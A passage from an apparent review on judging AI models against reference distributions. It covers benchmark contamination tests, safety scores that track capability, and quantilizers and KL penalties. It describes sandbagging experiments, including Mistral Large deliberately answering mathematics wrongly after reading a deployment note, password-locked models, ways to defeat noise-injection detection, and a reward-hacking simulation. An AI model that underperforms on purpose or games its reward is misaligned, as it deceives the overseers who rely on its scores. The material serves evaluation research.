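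That example shows why direct measurement may be impossible. If officials reject a bid, they never find out how well the bidder would have done the work, so nobody can calculate the error rate of either the officials or the AI. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the difference between an AI system and the process it would replace when the correct answers are unknown, late or too expensive to obtain. Lee and colleagues caution that nobody may ever have formally certified the old process. If nobody has, showing that the AI is "no worse" shows only that it is as good as something people are used to.

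### Predicting what a score should be

Reference models can also help an evaluator decide whether to trust a score. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which often includes the questions in public benchmarks. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, call a model contaminated if its benchmark score is inflated in a way that doesn't carry over to similar tests. Their method works as follows:

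1. Choose a second benchmark that tests the same ability. It can contain rephrased versions of the original questions, new questions of the same type, or questions from a different existing test.
2. Run a set of reference models on both benchmarks.
3. Find the suspect model's percentile among the reference models on the second benchmark, and look up the score at that percentile on the original. This is the score to expect.
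4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one, and use repeated resampling of the models and questions to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

Let S(M) be the model's score on the original benchmark and S′(M) its score on the second, and let F and F′ be the shares of reference models at or below a given score on each. The estimated inflation is

δ = S(M) − F⁻¹(F′(S′(M)))

Dekoninck and colleagues fit a smooth curve because a small set of models gives a very jagged F. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the original. It scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

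The test flags a model only if its score is high compared with what its other results predict. A strong model that does well on both benchmarks therefore passes, even if its scores are unusually high.

To test ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues trained 61 usable models on benchmark questions or rephrased versions of them, and used 20 reference models for comparison. When the second benchmark contained rephrased questions, ConStat detected 89.1% of the models trained on the original wording. When it contained new questions of the same type, ConStat detected 98.4% of all 61 models. The best rival methods reached 84.8% and 70.5%, even with tuning that wouldn't be possible in practice. ConStat's estimates of score inflation closely matched the true values (r² = 0.94).

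Some of the reference models were contaminated. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested each one against the others, they found four cases of inflation of about 3 to 8 points on new questions. They removed one model, Mistral-7b-v0.1, and kept two suspicious Llama models. Contaminated references raise the expected score, which makes the test less likely to flag other models. If every reference were equally contaminated, that inflation would count as normal.

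A large difference can also have an innocent explanation. The small model Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8k, a mathematics benchmark, than expected from its result on another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect this is because GSM8k lets models write out their reasoning, while the other test requires an immediate answer.

The same approach could help with safety metrics. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse the wording in a published question bank. An evaluator could write a second bank, measure how often the model refuses those questions, and use reference models to predict its refusal rate on the published bank. If the actual rate were much higher than predicted, that would suggest the model had learned the published wording. The evaluator would have to keep the second bank private, because a developer who trained on both could inflate both scores and hide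 the difference. Even a perfect match between the predicted and actual rates would show only that the score was genuine, and the model might still comply with far too many harmful requests.

### Does a safety score just follow capability?

A genuine score may still measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether scores on safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable. If they do, a company could train a larger model and present the better score as progress on safety.

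They took models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They standardised the scores and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models. For 26 chat models, this combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. They then adjusted the safety benchmarks so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark and the capability score.

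| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
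| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks. By this standard, the first three safety benchmarks measure much the same thing as ordinary tests of ability. On the last two, more capable models tended to do worse.

The choice of metric can matter more than the topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so it is misleading for comparing the calibration of different models.

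These correlations are uncertain. A correlation of −0.50 across 26 independent models would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.74 to −0.14, and these models aren't fully independent, because several come from the same families. A strong correlation doesn't make a benchmark irrelevant to safety. If a more capable medical assistant makes fewer dangerous mistakes, patients benefit even if nobody did safety research. A weak correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

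A model's rank among older models may therefore mostly reflect its capability. A new model could come top on ETHICS just because it is larger. An evaluator could correct for this by comparing it with models of similar capability, much as a redistricting ensemble compares maps of the same state. But if capable models are generally more sycophantic, a very sycophantic model could look normal for its ability, and the comparison would hide the problem it was meant to reveal. The redistricting analogy also fails here because developers choose to build and release more capable models, whereas mapmakers have no control over where a state's voters live.

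### Small sets of related models

An evaluator has far fewer AI models to compare than a redistricting analyst has maps. With n reference models, the smallest possible rank p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.001 would take 999 reference models.

Many of these models also resemble each other. They share training data, methods and sometimes weights, so a second model may add little information to the first. Suppose that n scores have the same variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

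σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent scores it would be σ² divided by their number. The n related models therefore inform the average as well as this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 30 models and a correlation of 0.5, n_eff is 30/15.5, or about 1.9. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

There is good evidence that models make related errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even if they came from different companies. These results make independence hard to assume, although the ρ in the formula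 would have to come from the safety scores themselves, not from the 60% figure. For attacks, there is some evidence in the other direction. PRISM Eval's preliminary results on three systems suggested that techniques that worked on one were often less effective on others.

A rank test requires only that the models be exchangeable, so correlation by itself doesn't invalidate it. A bigger problem is that models come in families. If 25 of 30 references were versions of one developer's model, a model from elsewhere might look extreme just because it came from a different family. An evaluator could count each family once, but this would leave even fewer references.

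### How a moving reference drifts

Suppose a regulator lets each release be up to 10% worse than the last. After ten releases at the limit, the harm has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If the original model complied with 5% of harmful requests, the tenth release after it would comply with about 13%.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this. The first step, from 5% to 5.5%, is only half a percentage point, but if the evaluator tests each model on its own sample of 300 requests, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. The gap between the tenth release and the original model is eight points, more than three times its standard error. An evaluator can detect the change by keeping the original model as a reference, or at least keeping its results on a test that still works.

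Some medical devices have reached the market through a long chain of comparisons. In the United States, manufacturers can get many devices cleared through the 510(k) process by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. That earlier device may have been cleared in the same way. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh and colleagues traced the chain of equivalence for the DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, back more than five decades. The manufacturer had recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation.

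One failed implant doesn't show how often such chains go wrong, but the US Institute of Medicine had already criticised the whole process in 2011. Regulators had never systematically assessed the safety of many of the original devices, so being equivalent to them didn't ensure that a new device was safe. The EU code raises a similar concern by accepting AI models that were on the market before July 2025, although a developer can't use one if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

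Some AI developers have used a fixed reference to prevent drift. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic's initial risk assessments compared models with the situation in 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this kind of baseline "pre-AI" and one that includes the most dangerous models already available "post-AI". A post-AI baseline can drift because each release can add a small risk and then become part of the baseline for the next.

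The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", but also gives two reasons against a permanently fixed baseline. A careful developer could fall behind less careful ones, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Developers can deal with the second problem by reporting both comparisons, since neither a small increase over current models nor a large increase over 2023 is enough for a decision on its own.

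### When nobody knows an acceptable level

Defenders of relative rules can reply that setting an absolute limit requires knowledge that often doesn't exist. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. An evaluator may have good evidence that one model helps an attacker more than another does, but no basis for estimating how many attacks either would cause.

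Other industries use relative rules for similar reasons. A European transport principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This is reasonable for trains because people know and broadly accept the accident record of the existing ones. A new train also usually replaces an old one, so if the number of journeys stays the same, a train that is no more dangerous adds no harm.

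An AI system that replaces officials in evaluating bids for government contracts fits this pattern fairly well, if someone has examined how the officials performed. A new chatbot released alongside a competitor's doesn't fit it, because both remain in use and may lack a long safety record. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

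## Comparing a model with resampled versions of itself or its test

Existing AI models make a poor reference set because there are few of them and many are related. An evaluator can instead build a reference set by randomly changing one thing about a model or its test and leaving the rest alone. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption the evaluator tries to reject, is usually that the real model or test is an ordinary product of the same random process.

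| What the evaluator redraws | What stays the same | What an extreme result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The random choices made in training | Training data and method | The developer picked a favourable run, or did something the stated method leaves out |
| Small changes to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The test, and most of what the model has learned | The model was hiding an ability |
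| The order of the questions | The model and the questions | The model saw the published test in training |
| The wording of the questions | The model and the skill tested | The model learned the published wording |

### New random seeds

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, including the starting weights and the order in which a model sees its data. In 2022, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described machine learning as underspecified, because many different models can meet the same accuracy target on the same data. Models that differ only in their seed can be almost equally accurate overall but disagree on individual cases and differ in measured bias, as Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

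Chang and colleagues measured whether refusals vary in the same way. They started with 75 models of a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three had different seeds for pretraining, the long first stage of training. Each model was given the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the success rates of the individual prompts matched.

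| What two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Training data and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Training data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends much more on its particular pretraining run than on its data. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was the most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs trained on the same data in different runs. Even if a developer published its seed, an auditor couldn't repeat the run to check that the developer had released its first model and not its best. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, the average correlation between the three models was only 0.844, because computer chips don't carry out the calculations in exactly the same way each time.

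An outlier test would probably use the overall rate at which jailbreaks succeed. A single model's rate had a standard error of 3.4 percentage points as an estimate of the average across models trained on the same data. If the variation is roughly normal, a test at the 5% level would flag a model only if its rate was more than about 7 points from that average. A developer could also train ten models and pick the best, which would have a success rate about 5 points below average with no improvement in the method. These figures are rough because the judging model missed many refusals.

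Seeds also matter in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. But fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case, so the variation didn't hide the main effect.

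Computing time is the main obstacle to testing larger models this way. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on a single advanced chip. An evaluator needs at least 19 reruns for a rank p-value of 0.05, or about 285,000 chip-hours for a model of that size.

### Equally accurate alternatives

An evaluator can compare a model with any others that do the job equally well, instead of retraining with one method. US discrimination law includes such a comparison, which Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examine in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*. Suppose a rejected loan applicant shows that a lender's model approves one group less often than another. The lender can reply that the model serves a legitimate business need because it predicts repayment well. The applicant can still win by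 producing a less discriminatory alternative, such as an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in approval rates.

This standard is stricter than an outlier test. A lender's model could have a smaller gap than 90% of the equally accurate alternatives and still fail because one of the other 10% has an even smaller gap.

Lenders might argue that an accurate model has to have a gap if the groups repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues show that this is true only of extremely accurate models. They define a model's utility as

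U = (share of good applicants approved) − λ × (share of bad applicants approved)

where λ is the relative cost of approving a bad applicant. Take λ = 1 and two groups of 500 applicants, of whom 300 in the first group and 200 in the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so its approval rates are 60% and 40% and its utility is 1. Rejecting 100 good applicants from the first group closes the gap and lowers the utility to 0.8. Any model with a utility of 0.8 or less therefore has, on paper, an alternative that is at least as useful and has no gap. But constructing that alternative requires knowing in advance who will repay, so the result doesn't show that the lender could have found it.

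A bigger problem is that the applicant can tailor a rule to the data used to test it. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and only after years, so a court would have to measure accuracy on the lender's older data. It could measure the approval gap on people who recently sought loans. The applicant could then submit a rule that approves exactly the people in the older data who repaid, and everyone in the recent data. This rule would have perfect accuracy on the older data and no approval gap on the recent data, but it would be useless for lending. A flexible enough model can do much the same thing less obviously.

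Developers normally guard against this by testing on data kept out of training, but in a lawsuit the applicant may already have seen all of it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition will work. They propose that a court ask whether the alternative, given its complexity, can reasonably be expected to do as well on new applicants. People who apply after the alternative is submitted could provide a fresh test of the approval gap, but they can't provide one of accuracy until their loans come due.

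Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search that a firm could run before releasing a model. They trained 10,000 random forests, a common type of prediction model, on random resamples of an income dataset. They repeatedly drew 100 of these models, kept the one with the smallest gap on a second set of data, and measured its performance on a third. On average, the selected model's gap was about one percentage point smaller than the mean gap of the 100, and its utility was slightly higher. On a much smaller credit dataset, the search produced no significant improvement.

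In the income experiment, the chosen model had the smallest gap of the 100 on the third set only 37% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often pass over a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against penalising firms for this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the uncertainty with a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Failure to reject the null may just mean that there was too little data.

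A regulator could similarly ask whether the developer of a language model could have trained an equally capable one that complied with fewer harmful requests. If so, some of the harm was avoidable, but the harm could be unacceptable even if no such model was possible.

### Adding noise to the weights

Retraining a large model is expensive, but changing its weights slightly is cheap. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used this to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Their method works as follows:

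1. Measure the model's score b with its weights unchanged.
2. Add random noise to the weights and test again, for 100 noise levels from very weak to strong enough to make the model incoherent.
3. Repeat step 2 with five different sets of random numbers, and let m be the best score from any of these tests.
4. Calculate the improvement ratio, φ = m/b.

Adding noise to a model that is already performing as well as it can should make it perform worse. If the model is sandbagging, some noise may disrupt whatever makes it underperform before destroying the ability itself.

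| Model | Test | φ when trying | φ when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B | hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral Large | school mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio is usually slightly above 1 even for a model that is trying, because m is the best of about 500 scores and a few of those will be high by chance.

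In the first three rows, the researchers had told the model to answer badly. In the last row, which is more realistic, they told Mistral Large to do its best, but it came across a developer's note saying that a model that did too well in mathematics would not be deployed. It then answered only two thirds of 30 problems correctly, and sometimes wrote that it was answering wrongly on purpose. Two noisy versions of the model answered all 30 correctly. A simple classifier that used only φ distinguished sandbagging from normal performance with 96% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

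This resembles the local test for maps, which makes small random changes to a map and checks whether its partisan advantage survives. In that test, a map is suspicious if it scores higher than nearly all its neighbours. An honest model, however, should score higher than its neighbours because training has adjusted its weights to perform well, so a model is suspicious if its neighbours do better.

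A theorem also limits the map test's false alarms when the map is a typical product of a known random process. There is no such process for honest models, so Tice and colleagues had to learn from examples which ratios are normal. They argue that sandbagging raises the ratio so much that an evaluator doesn't need an honest version of the same model for comparison.

A year later, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify which models were trained this way. It classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two of the five after it was allowed to train the models.

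The blue team didn't use weight noise during the game, but the researchers tried it afterwards, when they already knew the answers. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was performing well. This difference was statistically significant, but the two sets of ratios overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of about 0.116 and 0.076. If both sets are roughly normal, a cut-off halfway between the averages would miss about 40% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method was unreliable and couldn't distinguish sandbagging from an innocent failure to elicit a model's best performance.

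One possible reason for the weaker result is that the red team trained its models to underperform, while most of Tice and colleagues' models were only instructed to, and noise may disrupt instructed underperformance more easily. This can't be the whole explanation, because two of Tice and colleagues' models also had passwords, with ratios of 5.0 and 3.1. The red team had made its models harder to catch by training them to imitate a weaker model's answers. A developer who expected a noise test could also add noise during training, so that the model still scores low when the test adds noise.

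Fine-tuning on a single correct answer worked better, restoring the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tasks where they had underperformed. But it also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. An evaluator who only wants to measure a model's capability can use the higher score without deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

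### Shuffling the questions

An evaluator can get a much firmer null hypothesis by keeping the model fixed and shuffling the order of the test questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) used this method to check whether a model had seen a benchmark during training. A language model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has memorised. If its training data included a benchmark file, it may assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in any other.

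Suppose a benchmark has four questions, which can appear in 24 orders, and its publisher shuffled them before release. An evaluator joins the questions in each order and records the probability the model assigns to the resulting text. If the model never saw the file, the published order has a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4%, of receiving the highest probability. This is true even if the model assigns higher probability to some orders, such as those with long questions at the end, because the shuffle was equally likely to produce any order.

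The benchmark's questions are exchangeable because the publisher shuffled them. Shuffling takes one line of code and makes the null hypothesis true, whereas redistricting analysts have to argue that their software produces a fair sample of maps. A publisher who didn't shuffle has to argue that the order carries no information, which is harder than shuffling.

Real benchmarks have too many possible orders to test them all, so the evaluator draws m at random. If the model assigns r of them a probability at least as high as that of the published order, the p-value is (r + 1)/(m + 1), the same formula as for maps. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01.

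Oren and colleagues get stronger evidence from the same amount of computing by dividing the benchmark into blocks of consecutive questions and shuffling within each one. For every block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version. If the model hasn't seen the benchmark, these differences should average about zero. Suppose five blocks give differences of 1.2, 0.4, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.6. The average is 0.6, about 2.7 times its standard error of 0.22, which gives a p-value of about 0.03.

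The method was tested on a model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The method detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. One test set that appeared ten times had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Further experiments suggested that detection becomes reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues then checked five existing models against eight public benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. With 38 tests, at least one p-value would be that low by chance about 4% of the time, so they treat the result as borderline. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to multilingual benchmarks and flagged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral on four of those benchmarks.

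The difference could come from contamination or from the benchmarks themselves. One of the four, XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage. If the published file keeps those questions together, a model that was not trained on it may still assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one. Oren and colleagues suspected a similar problem in at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU, a large benchmark of academic subjects. To check for false alarms, they also ran their test on a model trained only on biomedical text, which could not have included the benchmarks.

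A developer can defeat the test by shuffling or rewording the questions before training on them. Oren and colleagues designed it for accidental contamination, where an unaltered benchmark ends up in a large collection of internet text. The test also doesn't measure whether contamination raised the model's score, which ConStat estimates.

### Rewording and repeating the questions

Rewording the questions can catch a model that has learned the published wording without memorising the file. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

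The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be consistently correct across repeated tries and all variants in a family, those five averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%. Of the 12 models whose results the paper charts, the weakest scored below 20%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

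A fall like this doesn't by itself show that the wording matters, because requiring several correct answers in a row lowers the score anyway. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would answer four in a row correctly 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. To detect tuning, an evaluator has to compare the published version of a question with its variants.

An evaluator could do this with a rank test for refusals. The evaluator writes four versions of each harmful request, publishes one at random and keeps the others private. Later, the evaluator looks at the requests where the model refuses exactly one version. If the model hasn't learned the published wording, the refused version will be the published one about a quarter of the time. With 40 such requests, the expected count is 10, and 20 or more would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

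Kelly and colleagues' benchmark wasn't designed for this comparison. They kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models had failed it at least once in four tries. The originals may therefore be harder for those models than the variants, which would hide some of the effect of tuning. Because of this selection, the scores also don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in ordinary use.

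A developer could game the comparison by training on many rewordings of each question. This might fix the problem, since a model that handles every rewording has arguably learned the skill. But if the evaluator generates variants predictably, the model could learn those variants and still fail when a user words the request differently.

Repeated tries matter for safety even if nobody has tuned the model, because a malicious user needs only one harmful answer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying at a rate of 7.8% at the least random setting and 19.4% at a more random one. Among prompts that ever received a harmful answer, the median expected number of tries to get one was two. Testing each prompt only once can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Repeating the prompts gives a better estimate of how often it gives harmful answers,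 but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

### What these comparisons can't detect

A regulator learns less from a rejection when the null hypothesis is more certain. A publisher can guarantee that a benchmark's order is random, but an evaluator can then use the order test only to detect whether the model has seen that file. It would be more useful to know whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities, but to test that with weight noise, an evaluator has to assume how an honest model would respond to the noise.

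Suppose a developer trains a capable model without teaching it to refuse anything. The model complies with almost every harmful request. Models retrained with new seeds do the same, so it isn't an outlier among them. Adding noise doesn't reveal hidden ability, because the model was already performing as well as it could. The safety benchmark wasn't in its training data, so it should not assign a higher probability to the published order of the requests than to a shuffled one, and it complies with the published requests as readily as with reworded ones. None of these tests would flag the model for tuning or concealment, but it would fail a 5% limit on compliance.

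## When a reference distribution limits the harm from optimisation

The tests in the last two sections begin after a developer has chosen a model. The developer can also use a reference distribution to make the choice. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed this in a 2016 workshop paper on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer picks an option at random from the best-scoring part of a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take, instead of taking the option with the best score.

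### Picking at random from the top

Let D(a) be the probability of option a in the reference distribution. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Rank the options by their score on the proxy metric.
2. Starting from the best, keep options until they make up a chosen share q of the reference distribution.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to D(a).

The kept options have a total probability of q, so the last step divides each one's probability by q. The probability Q(a) that the quantilizer picks option a therefore satisfies

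Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm from option a, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

Expected harm is at most 1/q times its value in the reference distribution. If q is 0.01 and expected harm in the reference distribution is 0.0001, the bound is 0.01. Nobody has to know which options are harmful, and the bound holds even if the metric scores the harmful ones highest.

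Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely options and one causes a disaster, with a harm of 1. A flawed metric gives that option the top score, so an agent that maximises the metric always picks it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 100 options, so it causes the disaster 1% of the time. Its expected harm is 0.01, the most the bound allows.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this limit on harm. To guarantee the limit for every possible kind of harm, a strategy can't make any option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. A quantilizer increases the probability of the highest-scoring options by this full factor.

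### Passing a percentile test gives no such bound

Now suppose that a regulator accepts any of the 10,000 options that score at or below the 95th percentile. This rule limits only the score, so an optimiser can pick the worst option that passes. If the disaster is among the 9,500 that pass, a developer can submit it with probability 1, which is 10,000 times its probability in the reference distribution. With a million options, the factor would be a million.

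If the regulator drew at random from the options that pass, no option would be more than 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely as under the reference distribution. North Carolina used a lottery of this kind to choose among computer-drawn maps.

A mapmaker who chooses the best of n neutral maps is an intermediate case. The chosen map is one of the n, and the chance that a given map appears in n draws is at most n times its chance in one draw. Expected harm is therefore at most n times the reference value, even if the mapmaker picks the worst map in the batch. This limit does not apply to a short-burst search, even if the resulting map is at the same percentile.

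### Why harm needs its own measure

The derivation assumed that harm is never negative. An evaluator might instead measure the net effect of everything the proxy leaves out, so that benefits from some options offset harm from others. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens then. If the average net loss in the reference is at most k, and no option has an unmeasured benefit greater than b, the expected loss from a quantilizer is at most

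k/q + b(1 − q)/q

With k = 0.0001, q = 0.01 and no unmeasured benefits, the bound is 0.01, as before. If some options have an unmeasured benefit of 0.01, the bound rises to 1. The average harm may be low only because those benefits offset a lot of harm from other options, and the quantilizer may select the harmful options without the beneficial ones.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them on the top-scoring demonstrations. In one task, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. An agent trained to maximise that proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximising agents on all three tasks, but they did substantially better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. On a pinball game, the one task where the theory offered a guarantee, they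 did somewhat worse than the imitating agent. These agents only approximated a quantilizer, because they had to learn the distribution from a limited number of demonstrations.

### Penalties for moving away from a reference

*Quantilization*, a wiki page, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language model developers commonly use a penalty instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is an imperfect proxy, so they subtract from its score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the starting model.

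The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model P and a reference D, it is

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / D(x))

To calculate the KL divergence, each reply's probability under the trained model is divided by its probability under the reference. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's replies, and it is zero if the models are identical. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where the developer chooses β. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each option it keeps 100 times as likely as it is under the reference, so its KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

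A limit on an average of logarithms can leave room for a few replies that become vastly more likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show when this matters. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. (A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing what to do.)

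Suppose that under the reference distribution, the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. If a trained model produced errors above 1,000 in 1% of its replies, instead of one in a billion, its average reward would rise by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it produced errors above a million in 0.001% of its replies, its average reward would again rise by about 15, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003. If true utility is light-tailed, its average has to stay close to the reference value as the KL divergence approaches zero, so average reward could rise substantially with almost no improvement in true utility.

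The same construction can raise expected harm without limit if harm is heavy-tailed. But a small KL divergence does limit the increase in expected harm when harm has a known maximum. If no reply can do harm greater than 1, a standard inequality limits the increase over the reference value to √(KL/2), which is about 0.27 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

Training may not find such policies, and Kwa and colleagues looked for signs that it could. The rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, seemed mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its replies would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They couldn't search every possible text, and future reward models may have different errors.

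They prove that weakening the penalty eventually makes utility as high as you like if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit. However, they think real reward models violate the independence assumption. In one of their counterexamples, the metric is noisy for ordinary replies and exact for unusually good or bad ones. The highest scores then come from ordinary replies whose errors inflate their scores, so selecting for them does not improve utility. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that over-optimising a metric can then harm the goal. It also shows that the falling correlation El-Mhamdi and Hoang found for normal distributions can be benign, because the goal itself keeps improving.

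Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing at random among options above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected utility returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q can therefore do no better on average than the reference distribution, and it also has a looser limit on its harm.

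### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a reference policy to define reward hacking. A proxy counts as sensible only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. In one simulation, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed, which goes with shorter journeys under normal driving. The optimised cars block the slip road so that traffic on the motorway can move freely, and the drivers behind them wait indefinitely.

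They recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖D) = Σ P(x)² / D(x) − 1

This averages the ratio P(x)/D(x) instead of its logarithm, so a reply that becomes a million times as likely increases the average far more. The table compares a quantilizer with the two heavy-tailed examples above.

| Policy | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 100 |
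| Errors above 1,000 in 1% of replies | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Errors above a million in 0.001% of replies | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10 trillion |

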